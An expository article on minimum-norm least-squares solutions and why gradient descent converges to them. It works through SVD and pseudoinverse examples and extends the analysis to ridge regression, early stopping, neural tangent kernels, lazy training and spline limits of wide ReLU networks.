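# Minimum-norm least-squares solutions as implicit regularisation in neural-network training

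## Least-squares problems with many solutions

A minimum-norm least-squares solution is the shortest of all the parameter vectors that minimise the squared error on a set of data. The idea comes from linear algebra, where it picks one solution to a system of equations that has infinitely many. It matters in machine learning because many neural networks have more parameters than training examples. Such a network can fit its training data exactly with countless parameter settings, and two settings that give the same outputs on every training example may give different outputs on new ones.

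Gradient descent is the step-by-step procedure behind most neural-network training. When a linear least-squares problem has many solutions, gradient descent started from zero reaches the one with the smallest norm, even though the objective includes no penalty on large parameters. Researchers call this tendency implicit regularisation because it comes from the training procedure itself. The linear algebra is settled, but researchers disagree about whether the tendency helps prediction and how far it carries over to real networks.

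### The model and its errors

Linear regression predicts a number, the label, as a weighted sum of input features. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer introduce it in *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) with an imagined data set of 50 surfing wipeouts. The label is the number of seconds the surfer stays under water, and the features are wave height, wave period, water depth and wind speed. With n examples and p parameters, the inputs form the rows of an n × p data matrix X, the labels form a vector y, and the parameters form a vector w, so the predictions on the training inputs are Xw. The squared training error is ‖y − Xw‖², the sum of the squared gaps between labels and predictions. A least-squares solution is any w that minimises this sum.

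Labels are rarely an exact function of the inputs. The usual assumption is y = Xβ + ε, where β holds the true parameters and ε is label noise with mean zero and variance σ². Test error is the expected squared error on a new example from the same source. Even a model with exactly the right β would have a test error of σ², because the new label is also noisy. Excess risk is a fitted model's test error minus that of the best possible predictor under this assumption. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) measures risk this way, leaving out the noise in the new label.

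Excess risk is the squared bias plus the variance, averaged over new inputs. Both terms are defined by refitting w many times on the same training inputs, with new label noise each time. The bias at a new input is the difference between the average prediction and the true value, and the variance is the average squared difference between the predictions and their average. A model interpolates when it fits every training label exactly, including any noise in the labels.

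### Two ways to have more than one solution

A vector w minimises the training error exactly when the residuals y − Xw are orthogonal to every column of X. This condition is the normal equations, XᵀXw = Xᵀy. If the columns of X are linearly independent, XᵀX has an inverse and the only solution is (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy. With 50 wipeouts and five unknowns (four features and a constant), one would expect a single solution.

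A least-squares problem has more than one solution when some non-zero vector z satisfies Xz = 0, because adding z to w leaves every training prediction unchanged. The vectors that satisfy this equation form the null space of X, and the weighted sums of the training inputs form its row space. The two spaces are orthogonal, and every parameter vector splits in exactly one way into a row-space part, which determines the training predictions, and a null-space part, which has no effect on them.

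The smallest under-determined problem, with fewer independent equations than unknowns, has a single training example. Let the input be (1, 2) and the label 5, so that the equation is

w₁ + 2w₂ = 5.

The weight vectors (1, 2) and (5, 0) both solve w₁ + 2w₂ = 5. The first has length √5, about 2.24, and the second has length 5. At the new input (1, 0), the first predicts 1 and the second predicts 5, and the training data gives no reason to prefer either. The row space consists of the multiples of (1, 2), and the null space consists of the multiples of (2, −1). Solutions differ only by vectors in the null space, so they all make the same prediction at any input in the row space, such as (2, 4). Belkin (2021), in *Fit without fear*, remarks that many linear functions fit the data in an over-parameterised problem and that most of them generalise poorly, so zero training error alone does not show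 that a solution will generalise well.

In a rank-deficient problem, the columns of X are linearly dependent, and an exact fit need not exist. For example, two training examples might have the same input (1, 1) but different labels, 1 and 3. No w can fit both labels, because each w gives only one prediction per input. The least-squares fit predicts 2 for both examples, with a squared training error of 2, and every w with w₁ + w₂ = 2 achieves it. The shortest such w is (1, 1), with length about 1.41, while (2, 0) has length 2. Both give the same predictions on the training inputs, but at (1, 0) they predict 1 and 2 respectively.

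In the second example, the labels contradict each other and the inputs leave a direction undetermined. *Revisiting Liu and Katz (2006) and Zigunov and Charonko (2024b)* (2024), a paper on computing pressure in fluids, distinguishes these two problems, with least squares handling the contradiction and the minimum norm handling the non-uniqueness. The first example has only the non-uniqueness. Any problem with p larger than n also has dependent columns, so the two cases overlap. But when the rows of X are linearly independent, an exact fit exists for any labels.

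### The singular value decomposition and the pseudoinverse

One formula covers both examples. It rests on the singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

X = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + sᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ.

Here r is the rank of X, the number of its linearly independent columns. The vectors v₁, …, vᵣ are perpendicular unit vectors in parameter space, u₁, …, uᵣ are perpendicular unit vectors in label space, and the singular values s₁ ≥ … ≥ sᵣ are positive. A unit step in w along vᵢ moves the training predictions by sᵢ along uᵢ. The vectors v₁, …, vᵣ span the row space, and a further p − r perpendicular unit vectors, vᵣ₊₁, …, vₚ, span the null space.

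The derivation that Bandeira and colleagues give goes as follows. Write w in these coordinates, as w = a₁v₁ + … + aₚvₚ. The squared training error becomes

(u₁ᵀy − s₁a₁)² + … + (uᵣᵀy − sᵣaᵣ)² + a remainder,

where the remainder is the part of y that no choice of w can reach. Each bracket vanishes when aᵢ = uᵢᵀy / sᵢ. The coordinates aᵣ₊₁ to aₚ appear nowhere, so the fit leaves them free. The squared length of w is a₁² + … + aₚ², and it is smallest when the free coordinates are all zero. The minimum-norm solution is therefore

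ŵ = (u₁ᵀy / s₁)v₁ + … + (uᵣᵀy / sᵣ)vᵣ.

In the first example, the only singular value is √5, with v₁ = (1, 2)/√5 and u₁ = 1. The coefficient is 5/√5 = √5, and multiplying it by v₁ gives (1, 2). In the second example, s₁ = 2 and both u₁ and v₁ equal (1, 1)/√2. The labels (1, 3) have a component of 2√2 along u₁. Dividing this by 2 gives √2, and multiplying by v₁ gives (1, 1).

Every other solution is ŵ plus a nonzero null-space vector z, as *Regularization of Inverse Problems* (2020) states in general form. Since ŵ lies in the row space and z is perpendicular to it, the Pythagorean theorem gives ‖ŵ + z‖² = ‖ŵ‖² + ‖z‖², so every other solution is longer than ŵ. For example, the solution (5, 0) is (1, 2) plus (4, −2), and the squared lengths are 25 = 5 + 20.

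The matrix that maps y to ŵ is the pseudoinverse X⁺, so ŵ = X⁺y. E. H. Moore described it in 1920 and Roger Penrose, independently, in 1955. Penrose applied it to least squares in *On best approximate solutions of linear matrix equations* (1956). Nick Higham, in *what is the pseudoinverse of a matrix* (2023), calls the minimum-norm property its most important one. The property holds for any system, whether it has too many equations or too few. If the columns of X are independent, X⁺ is (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ, which gives ordinary least squares. If the rows are independent, X⁺ is Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹, so ŵ is a weighted sum of the training inputs. The product X⁺X projects any parameter vector orthogonally onto the row space of X.

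### The limit of ridge regression

Ridge regression makes the wish for small parameters explicit. It minimises

‖y − Xw‖² + λ‖w‖²,

where λ > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. (Some authors, Hastie and colleagues among them, divide the squared error by n, which rescales λ.) The solution is (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy, where I is the identity matrix, and the inverse exists for every positive λ even when XᵀX has none. In SVD coordinates the only change from the minimum-norm formula is that the multiplier 1/sᵢ becomes sᵢ/(sᵢ² + λ).

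As λ shrinks to zero, each multiplier tends to 1/sᵢ. The null-space coordinates are zero for every positive λ, so they are also zero in the limit, which is therefore ŵ. Kobak, Lomond and Sanchez (2020), in *The Optimal Ridge Penalty for Real-world High-dimensional Data Can Be Zero*, prove this limit for exact fits with a similar one-line argument. In the first example, the ridge solution is 5/(5 + λ) times (1, 2). It is (0.5, 1) at λ = 5 and about (0.83, 1.67) at λ = 1, and it moves along a straight line towards (1, 2) as λ falls.

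Taking the limit is different from setting λ to zero, because the objective has infinitely many minimisers when λ is zero but exactly one for any positive λ. This is why statisticians also call ŵ the "ridgeless" estimator. *Complex-Shifted Regularized Regression for Ill-Conditioned and Rank-Deficient Linear Models* (2026) proves that the real part of a complex-valued relative of ridge regression also tends to ŵ in the rank-deficient case.

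### In what sense the choice regularises

Unlike ridge regression, which accepts a worse fit to the training data in return for smaller parameters, the minimum-norm solution fits the training data as well as any other least-squares solution. It is the ordinary least-squares solution in the row space, with no shrinkage, and is zero in the null space. It is therefore a regulariser only in the narrow sense that it selects one of many equally good fits.

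The minimum-norm solution can still predict poorly. Suppose the true parameters in the first example are (3, 1), which also satisfy the equation. The minimum-norm solution (1, 2) recovers their row-space part but loses the remainder, (2, −1). At the input (1, 0), it predicts 1 when the true value is 3. The longer solution (5, 0) predicts 5, which is too high by the same amount. If the label carries noise e, the minimum-norm prediction becomes 1 + e/5, so its squared bias is 4 and its variance is σ²/25. Unless the noise is very large, almost all of the error comes from the part of the true parameters that the single training input leaves undetermined. Hastie and colleagues show that, in general, the bias of the minimum-norm solution depends only on the null-space part of β.

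An explicit ridge penalty does not recover the null-space part of β, because ridge solutions have no null-space part either, at any λ. The formula that Bandeira and colleagues give for the mean squared error of ridge regression omits the squared length of this part of β, which should be added whenever the rank is below p.

The choice of the shortest solution also depends on the units of the data. Recording the first feature in units ten times smaller changes the training input from (1, 2) to (10, 2). The shortest solution is then about (0.48, 0.10). For the same new case, now written (10, 0), it predicts 4.8, whereas the old solution predicted 1. When the columns are linearly independent, a change of units never alters a least-squares prediction.

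Bandeira and colleagues compare the minimum-norm solution to a physical system that settles into its lowest-energy state. This analogy gives no reason to think that the true parameters behind a data set have a small norm in arbitrarily chosen units. When the minimum-norm solution predicts well, the explanation has to lie in how β and the inputs are related.

### Very small singular values

The formula for ŵ divides by each singular value, so a very small one magnifies any label noise in its direction. Under the noise model above, the variances of the entries of ŵ add up to σ²(1/s₁² + … + 1/sᵣ²), so a single small sᵢ can account for most of the total.

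The pseudoinverse does not depend continuously on the data, as a slight change to the rank-deficient example shows. If the second input changes from (1, 1) to (1, 1.001) and the labels stay at 1 and 3, the columns become independent and the only exact fit is (−1999, 2000). The prediction at (1, 0) changes from 1 to −1999, and an error of 0.1 in one label would move each parameter by about 100. The singular values are now about 2 and 0.0005. In the original problem the second was exactly zero, so the pseudoinverse set the component in that direction to zero. Now it multiplies that component by about 2000.

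Milder versions of this problem are common in real data sets. *Interpretation of High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2023), which uses battery data, notes that least-squares estimates have very large variance and predict poorly on unseen data when X is ill-conditioned, meaning that the ratio of its largest to its smallest singular value is large. A matrix can be ill-conditioned by chance alone. For a matrix of independent Gaussian entries with p below n, Bandeira and colleagues put the ratio at about (√n + √p)/(√n − √p). With 100 examples, the ratio is roughly 6 for 50 parameters and 19 for 81. It keeps growing as p approaches n, where the test error peaks in double descent, the pattern in which error rises and then falls again as models grow.

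A ridge penalty smoothly shrinks the solution along directions with small singular values. In the example with nearly identical inputs, λ = 0.001 cuts the weak direction's multiplier from 2000 to about 0.5 and barely changes the strong one's. Numerical software more often uses a hard threshold. The least-squares routine in NumPy, the standard numerical library for Python, returns the minimiser of smallest norm and treats any singular value below a chosen fraction of the largest as zero. Oracle's *dgelss* documentation describes the same threshold in an older least-squares routine. A fraction of 0.001 would drop the weak direction in the example and bring the answer back to almost exactly (1, 1).

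NumPy's default fraction is far lower. It is the machine precision times the larger dimension of X, or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ for a two-by-two matrix in double precision. This is large enough to remove singular values that are nonzero only because of rounding, but it doesn't protect against label noise. With the default setting, the two nearly identical inputs still give (−1999, 2000).

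## Why gradient descent arrives at the minimum-norm solution

Gradient descent repeatedly moves the parameters a short way in the direction that reduces the training error fastest. For the squared error ‖y − Xw‖² this direction is Xᵀ(y − Xw), up to a factor of 2 that can go into the step size η. One step is therefore

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + ηXᵀ(y − Xwₜ).

Each step of gradient descent adds to w a weighted sum of the training inputs, where each input's weight is η times its current residual. Every step therefore lies in the row space of X, so the part of w in the null space of X never changes.

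### The row-space proof

Suppose training starts at w₀ = 0. Zero lies in the row space, so every later iterate does too, and so does the limit if the iterates converge. The steps vanish at the limit, so Xᵀ(y − Xw) = 0 there. These are the normal equations, so the limit is a least-squares solution.

The minimum-norm solution ŵ is the only least-squares solution in the row space, because every other one is ŵ plus a nonzero null-space vector. The limit of gradient descent must therefore be ŵ.

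The iterates converge whenever η is below 2/s₁², where s₁ is the largest singular value of X. Hastie and colleagues give the same proof with a stricter limit of 1/s₁². The proof doesn't require the solution to fit the data exactly.

For the equation w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 with η = 0.1, the first residual is 5, so the first step goes from (0, 0) to 0.1 × 5 × (1, 2) = (0.5, 1). The residual is now 2.5, and the next step reaches (0.75, 1.5). The residual halves each time, and the iterates move along a straight line to (1, 2). In the rank-deficient example, with labels 1 and 3 at the same input (1, 1), the iterates converge to (1, 1) because the two residuals there, −1 and 1, cancel in the sum.

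*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang et al., 2016) applies this argument to why large networks generalise. Parameters in the row space have the form w = Xᵀα, where α has one coefficient per training example. An exact fit then requires XXᵀα = y, which has a single solution when the training inputs are linearly independent. The matrix XXᵀ contains only inner products between training inputs.

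The coefficients α also show why gradient descent favours a small norm. *Iterative regularization for low complexity regularizers* (2022) notes that gradient descent on the squared error, started from zero, is equivalent to gradient descent on the dual of "minimise ½‖w‖² subject to Xw = y". Up to a sign convention, the dual minimises ½‖Xᵀα‖² − yᵀα. In the one-equation example this is 2.5α² − 5α, and α goes through 0, 0.5 and 0.75 on its way to 1. The dual objective includes the squared norm of w = Xᵀα, although the original squared error has no term that penalises the norm of w.

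### Starting somewhere other than zero

If gradient descent starts from an arbitrary point w₀, the row-space part of the parameters still converges to ŵ and the null-space part does not change, so the limit is ŵ plus the null-space part of w₀.

The limit is the least-squares solution nearest to w₀. The displacement from w₀ to the limit lies in the row space, so the Pythagorean argument that ŵ is the shortest solution applies again, with distances measured from w₀ instead of zero.

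The point (4, −2) lies in the null space of the one-equation example. Training from there produces the same residuals, and therefore the same steps, as training from zero, so it ends at (4, −2) + (1, 2) = (5, 0). This solution is about 2.24 from the starting point, whereas (1, 2) is 5 away. The two runs end at different solutions although they use the same data, objective and step size.

Gradient descent can also reach ŵ from nonzero starting points. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives the general condition, which is that w₀ lies in the row space. *On the Role of Initialization on the Implicit Bias* (2024) notes that, with a suitable starting point, gradient descent can converge to any chosen solution. The minimum-norm result therefore depends on both the algorithm and its starting point.

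An explicit ridge penalty removes this dependence. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* shows that, from any start, gradient descent with a small penalty λ converges to a point within order λ of ŵ. The penalty multiplies the null-space part by 1 − ηλ at every step, so this part can shrink slowly. With λ = 0.01 and η = 0.1, the factor is 0.999, and the null-space part needs about 700 steps to halve. After 50 steps, a run from (4, −2) is at about (4.80, 0.09), which fits the label almost exactly but is still close to the unpenalised limit (5, 0).

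### Progress along each singular direction

The singular value decomposition splits gradient descent into separate one-dimensional problems. Along vᵢ, the coordinate aᵢ has to reach uᵢᵀy/sᵢ, and each step multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − ηsᵢ². Starting from zero, the fraction completed after t steps is

1 − (1 − ηsᵢ²)ᵗ.

The corresponding fraction for ridge regression is

sᵢ²/(sᵢ² + λ).

Both fractions are close to 1 for large singular values and close to 0 for small ones. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, study the limit of very small steps, where the first fraction becomes 1 − exp(−ηtsᵢ²), and match it to ridge regression by setting λ = 1/(ηt). Ten steps of size 0.1 then correspond to λ = 1:

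| Squared singular value s² | Fraction completed after 10 steps (η = 0.1) | Ridge fraction (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.999 | 0.833 |
| 1 | 0.651 | 0.500 |
| 0.1 | 0.096 | 0.091 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

The two methods shrink directions with small singular values by almost the same amount, but gradient descent shrinks those with large singular values less. No choice of λ makes the fractions equal for every singular value.

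Early stopping therefore acts like a ridge penalty. The full least-squares solution multiplies the label noise along uᵢ by 1/sᵢ, but t steps of gradient descent with step size η at most 1/s₁² multiply it by at most ηtsᵢ. Weak directions, those with small sᵢ, therefore contribute little noise until training has run for a long time. The ridge multiplier has the matching bound sᵢ/λ. Both methods also leave any real signal in the weak directions mostly unfitted.

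The example with two nearly identical inputs, (1, 1) and (1, 1.001), shows how long this protection can last. Its only exact fit is (−1999, 2000). With η = 0.25, gradient descent from zero gets close to (1, 1) in a single step. After 1,000 steps it is still only at about (0.875, 1.125), and it needs roughly 11 million steps to cover half the distance to the exact fit. In such a problem, training would eventually reach the minimum-norm solution, but a run of realistic length gives a much shorter and more stable weight vector.

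Ali and colleagues also prove that, for step sizes below 1/s₁², each iterate is exactly the unique minimiser of the squared error plus a quadratic penalty whose strength varies by direction. Along vᵢ the strength is sᵢ²/((1 − ηsᵢ²)⁻ᵗ − 1). With the settings in the table, this is about 0.99 for s² = 0.01 and 0.005 for s² = 5, and it falls towards zero in every direction as t grows. They also show that the two methods have similar risk. In the 1970s, applied mathematicians were already stopping this iteration early to stabilise ill-posed problems.

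### Training on one example at a time

Practitioners usually train networks by stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from one example or a small batch. With one example, the step is η(yᵢ − xᵢᵀw)xᵢ, a multiple of a single training input. Iterates that start in the row space therefore stay there, and if they converge to a least-squares solution, it is the minimum-norm one.

When an exact fit exists, they do. The proof by Azizan and Hassibi (2018), in *Stochastic Gradient/Mirror Descent*, follows the distance from the current parameters to an arbitrary exact solution w*. If e is the current error on the chosen example, then one step gives

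‖w* − wₜ₊₁‖² = ‖w* − wₜ‖² − η(2 − η‖xᵢ‖²)e².

The amount subtracted does not depend on w*, so each step reduces the squared distance to every exact solution by the same amount, provided that η is below 2/‖xᵢ‖² for every training input. In the one-equation example, the first step from zero reduces the squared distance to (1, 2) from 5 to 1.25 and the squared distance to (5, 0) from 25 to 21.25, a drop of 3.75 in both.

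A squared distance cannot be negative, so the total of these reductions is finite and the errors must shrink to zero. The iterates therefore converge to a limit that fits every example that training keeps visiting. The squared distance from the iterate to this limit falls to zero, and the squared distance to every other solution falls by the same total, so no other solution was closer at the start. Stochastic gradient descent with a constant step size thus has the same limit as full gradient descent, whatever the order of the examples. *Last iterate convergence of SGD for Least-Squares in the Interpolation regime* (Varre, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion, 2021) gives explicit convergence rates for the final iterate, without averaging over earlier ones.

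When no exact fit exists, a constant step size prevents convergence, because at any w at least one example still has an error, and a step on that example moves the parameters. For example, if the input (1, 1) has the contradictory labels 1 and 3, and training alternates between the two examples with η = 0.1, the iterates settle into a cycle between about (0.94, 0.94) and (1.06, 1.06), on either side of the minimum-norm solution (1, 1). The iterates remain in the row space, so their null-space part is still zero and only the row-space part fails to converge.

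Shrinking the step size to zero restores convergence to ŵ, provided it shrinks slowly enough that the steps can still cover any distance. So does keeping the step size constant, drawing examples at random and averaging the iterates. *Non-strongly-convex smooth stochastic approximation with convergence rate O(1/n)* (2013) proves that this average's expected excess error falls in proportion to 1 over the number of steps, even when some singular values are arbitrarily small. Over-parameterised models with linearly independent training inputs need neither change, because they can always fit the data exactly.

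### From linear models to wide networks

A neural network's output f(x; θ) is not linear in its weights θ, so the row-space proof does not apply to it directly. But if the weights stay close to their initial values θ₀, the first-order Taylor expansion is accurate:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + φ(x)ᵀ(θ − θ₀).

Here φ(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights, evaluated at θ₀. The expansion is a linear regression model with features φ(x) and parameters δ = θ − θ₀, the change in the weights. The expansion can still be highly nonlinear in the input x. The regression targets are the initial network's residuals, y − f₀, where f₀ is the vector of its outputs on the training inputs.

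The weights start at random values, but the weight change starts at zero. If the rows of Φ are the feature vectors of the training inputs, the row-space proof gives δ = Φ⁺(y − f₀), the smallest weight change that fits the data. *On the Generalization Power of Overfitted Two-Layer Neural Tangent Kernel Models* (2021) gives this proof for a network with one hidden layer. Training minimises the distance from the random start, so the final weights need not be small. The initial function also contributes to predictions on new inputs, unless the network initially outputs zero.

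The inner product φ(x)ᵀφ(x′) is the neural tangent kernel. Its values on the training inputs form the matrix ΦΦᵀ, whose eigenvalues are the squared singular values of Φ. These eigenvalues replace s² in the progress factors. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao et al., 2019) gives the resulting formula for the linearised network's weights and outputs at every step, so one can compute them without running the training.

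If only the last layer trains, the network is exactly linear in the trained weights, so the linear analysis is exact. When all layers train, the analysis holds approximately, provided the weights stay close enough to θ₀ for φ to remain almost constant. Researchers call this lazy training.

### What makes training lazy

A model with two weights shows that lazy training depends on the output's gradient staying nearly constant. Let the output be the product ab, the label 1 and the starting point (a, b) = (c, 0). The initial output is zero and its gradient is (0, c), so training the linearised model changes only b, from 0 to 1/c. For c = 10, the linearised model predicts (10, 0.1), and gradient descent with very small steps ends at about (10.0005, 0.1). For c = 1, the prediction is (1, 1), but training ends at about (1.27, 0.79), and the gradient changes from (0, 1) to about (0.79, 1.27).

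Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, derive a general criterion for the squared error. Training is lazy when

‖y − f₀‖ × (size of the second derivative) / (size of the first derivative)²

is much smaller than 1, with both derivatives taken with respect to the weights at θ₀. This ratio is 1/c² in the two-weight model, or 0.01 and 1 in the two cases. Multiplying any model's output by a large constant α reduces the ratio in proportion to 1/α, as long as the initial output stays near zero. Laziness is therefore a matter of scale, and even small models can have it.

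Width matters because of the scaling that usually comes with it. In a network with one hidden layer of m units, training becomes lazy as m grows if the sum of the units' outputs is multiplied by 1/√m, but not if it is multiplied by 1/m. With the 1/√m scaling, each weight moves by a vanishing amount, but the many small movements together change the output enough to fit the labels.

Lee and colleagues prove the corresponding result for fully connected networks of any depth. The gap between the network's output and that of its linearised version is of order 1/√m throughout training, where m is now the width of every hidden layer. The theorem assumes

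- a fixed training set, with the width growing towards infinity;
- the squared error as the loss;
- a learning rate below a threshold set by the kernel's eigenvalues;
- a smallest kernel eigenvalue above zero on the training set.

Proofs of this kind look circular, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes them as a bootstrap. If the kernel is stable, the weights move little, and in a wide network, small weight movements keep the kernel stable. The kernel's smallest eigenvalue matters because fitting the data along a direction with a small eigenvalue requires a large change in the weights. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (Misiakiewicz and Montanari, 2023) gives a sufficient condition that becomes harder to meet as this eigenvalue shrinks, which happens, for example, when two training inputs have nearly the same features.

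### Which conditions ordinary training breaks

The approximation can hold far outside the theorem's conditions. Lee and colleagues trained a residual network, a standard image model, with 1,024 channels per layer on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, using small batches and momentum. Its outputs and accuracy stayed close to those of the linearised model, and they concluded that a surprising number of realistic networks may be in this regime. However, they modified the architecture to make it uniformly wide and chose learning rates small enough to approximate continuous training. The experiment shows that a practical architecture can train lazily, but not that it usually does.

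Ordinary training departs from these conditions in several ways. Networks have finite width and are trained on large data sets, and Lee and colleagues found that the gap grows with the size of the training set. Classifiers usually minimise cross-entropy, a loss based on the predicted probability of the correct class. Once every training example is classified correctly, scaling up the outputs always reduces this loss further, so no finite weights minimise it. In the same experiments, the linearised model could become much less accurate late in cross-entropy training. Practitioners also use larger learning rates, optimisers that rescale each weight's step, and weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero instead of θ₀.

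The most serious departure is that the features φ(x) change during training. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, state that practical networks often operate far from the lazy limit, and *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (2025) says the same of realistic models in general. *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry* (2026) notes that researchers developed newer rules for scaling wide networks so that features keep changing as width grows. Widening a network does not always bring it closer to the kernel description, and *Linearized Attention Cannot Enter the Kernel Regime at Any Practical Width* (2026) reports that the distance increases with width for a simplified form of attention, the mechanism by which language models combine information from different parts of a text.

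When Chizat and colleagues pushed standard convolutional image networks into the lazy regime, the networks performed worse, doing no better than some classical linear methods. The researchers judged it unlikely that lazy training explains why networks succeed on difficult high-dimensional tasks.

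## What minimum norm does to the learned function

The length of a parameter vector matters for prediction only through the function the parameters produce. In a model that is linear in its parameters, f(x) = φ(x)ᵀw, the features φ(x) determine which function each parameter vector w produces. These features may be the raw inputs, fixed nonlinear functions of the inputs, or the gradients of a wide network at initialisation.

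### The prediction as a weighted sum of kernels

The neural tangent kernel is one case of a kernel k(x, x′) = φ(x)ᵀφ(x′), which any set of features defines. Its values on the training inputs form an n × n matrix K. Since the minimum-norm parameters are a weighted sum of the training feature vectors, with weights α₁, …, αₙ, the prediction is

f̂(x) = α₁k(x₁, x) + … + αₙk(xₙ, x), where α = K⁻¹y.

If the training feature vectors are linearly dependent, K⁺ replaces K⁻¹. Each training example contributes one copy of the kernel, centred on its own input. The predictor depends on the features only through the kernel, so two feature sets with the same kernel give the same minimum-norm predictor, even if one set is much larger.

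The number of features can be infinite. Belkin describes a model whose features are waves with random frequencies. As the number of waves grows, the minimum-norm fit converges to the fit with the Gaussian kernel, which falls off with distance like a bell curve.

The norm of a function is the length of the shortest parameter vector that produces it. For the fitted function f̂, the squared norm is αᵀKα, which equals yᵀK⁻¹y. Of all the functions the features can express that fit the data exactly, f̂ has the smallest norm. Belkin presents this as choosing the smoothest function that fits the data, for some notion of smoothness.

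That notion can be far from the everyday one. Suppose the training inputs are 0 and 1, both with label 1, and the kernel is exp(−(x − x′)²/(2h²)). With h = 1, the minimum-norm prediction at 0.5 is about 1.10. With h = 0.1, the minimum-norm predictor also fits both labels, but it consists of two narrow spikes, and its value at 0.5 is below 0.00001.

### How feature scaling changes the choice

In the example w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, the minimum-norm prediction depends on the units of the second feature as well as those of the first. Multiplying the second feature by ten changes the training input from (1, 2) to (1, 20), and the prediction at (1, 0) falls from 1 to about 0.012.

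To see why, multiply the second feature by any c > 0 and write the function in the original units as b₁x₁ + b₂x₂. The parameter on the rescaled feature is b₂/c, so the squared norm is

b₁² + b₂²/c².

A feature with a larger scale needs a smaller weight to make the same contribution to the prediction, so using it adds less to the norm. In this example the solution has b₁ = 5/(1 + 4c²), which falls from nearly 5 to nearly 0 as c grows. Every exact fit between (5, 0) and (0, 2.5) is therefore the minimum-norm solution for some scaling of the second feature.

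The analyst can choose these scales directly in linear regression, but in a wide network the architecture and the distribution of the initial weights determine them.

### Wide networks and cubic splines

Jin and Montúfar (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression*, work out what this means for a network with one wide hidden layer. Its hidden units are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. With a single input x and m hidden units, the network computes

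f(x) = a₁[w₁x + b₁]₊ + … + aₘ[wₘx + bₘ]₊ + a constant,

where [z]₊ is the larger of z and 0. Each unit bends the function at one breakpoint, −bᵢ/wᵢ, where the slope changes by aᵢ|wᵢ|.

The input weights wᵢ and biases bᵢ start at a size that does not depend on the width m, while the output weights aᵢ start at order 1/√m. This makes the output much more sensitive to the output weights than to the input weights and biases, so training a wide network mainly changes the output weights. Jin and Montúfar prove that training only the output weights gives nearly the same function as training all the parameters. The breakpoints stay close to their random initial positions, and the network behaves like a linear model with fixed features [wᵢx + bᵢ]₊.

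The minimum-norm rule then determines how the network bends. Suppose that several units share a breakpoint and that the slope has to change by s there. The changes δᵢ in their output weights must satisfy

δ₁|w₁| + δ₂|w₂| + … = s.

This is one equation with several unknowns, and the squared length of its shortest solution is s²/(w₁² + w₂² + …), where the wᵢ are the units' input weights. A bend of a given size therefore adds less to the squared norm where many units have their breakpoints and where their input weights are large.

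As the width grows, the sum of squared input weights becomes a function ζ(x), the density of breakpoints at x times the average squared input weight of the units that bend there. The trained network approaches the function g that fits the training data and minimises

∫ (g″(x) − f₀″(x))² / ζ(x) dx,

where f₀ is the network's initial function. The theorem has several conditions:

- The starting weights and biases come from a distribution with light tails.
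- Training uses full-batch gradient descent on the squared error, with a small enough step size.
- The data set is fixed and the network is wide enough. The gap between network and spline is then of order 1/√m, with high probability.
- The comparison covers the range of the training inputs, wherever ζ is positive.
- The labels have had a suitable straight line subtracted from them.

The last condition is needed because a straight line has zero second derivative, so adding one doesn't increase the penalty in the spline problem, but a network needs some weight to represent it. Jin and Montúfar argue that the result still holds approximately for the original labels, and they suggest subtracting an ordinary linear regression fit in practice.

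If the input weights and biases are initialised from independent uniform distributions, and the range of the biases is wide enough, ζ is constant over the data. A network whose initial output is zero then learns approximately the natural cubic spline, the interpolating curve with the smallest integral of squared second derivative. With Gaussian distributions of equal variance, ζ is proportional to 1/(1 + x²)². The penalty on curvature is then 25 times as large at x = 2 as at 0, so the learned function tends to bend near the origin and stay straighter further out. The initial distribution therefore has the same effect as feature scaling, although practitioners usually choose it to make training work, not to express a belief about the target.

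The result also implies that if training stops early, after t steps, the network is close to a smoothing spline, which minimises the squared training error plus the same curvature integral weighted by a coefficient proportional to 1/t. With several input variables and a suitable uniform initialisation, training to completion changes the function by a sum of terms λⱼ‖x − xⱼ‖³, one for each training example as in the kernel formula, plus a linear function.

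### The norm of all the weights

Weight decay penalises the squares of all the weights, including those in the hidden layer, which leads to a different function norm. Savarese, Evron and colleagues (2019), in *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?*, derive this norm for a ReLU network with one input, one hidden layer and no limit on the number of units. They do not penalise the biases.

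The derivation starts from a single unit, a[wx + b]₊. Multiplying w and b by a positive number and dividing a by the same number leaves the unit's output unchanged. Its cost, ½(a² + w²), is smallest when |a| = |w|, where it equals |a||w|. This is exactly the size of the slope change at the unit's breakpoint. Adding up the units gives the total change of slope, and the full formula for the smallest cost of a function f is

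max( ∫ |f″(x)| dx, |f′(−∞) + f′(∞)| ).

The second term covers functions with a strong overall slope. The line f(x) = 2x never bends, for example, but it costs 4.

The first term contains an absolute value where the cubic-spline problem has a square. Suppose the slope has to increase by 1 and every unit has an input weight of 1. If 100 units share the increase equally, each has an output weight of 0.01, and the squares add up to 0.01. If one unit produces the whole increase, its squared output weight is 1. With fixed hidden units, the minimum-norm rule therefore spreads the bending over many units, which makes the curve smooth. The absolute value measures the total change of slope, which is 1 in both cases, so the norm of all the weights allows sharp corners.

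Savarese and colleagues prove that joining neighbouring data points with straight lines achieves the minimum cost if the slopes beyond the outermost points are chosen well. Other functions generally achieve it too. The researchers trained two networks, one with 20 hidden units and one with 100, on the same ten points with a very small weight penalty. Both reached the minimum cost of 4.35 but learned different functions.

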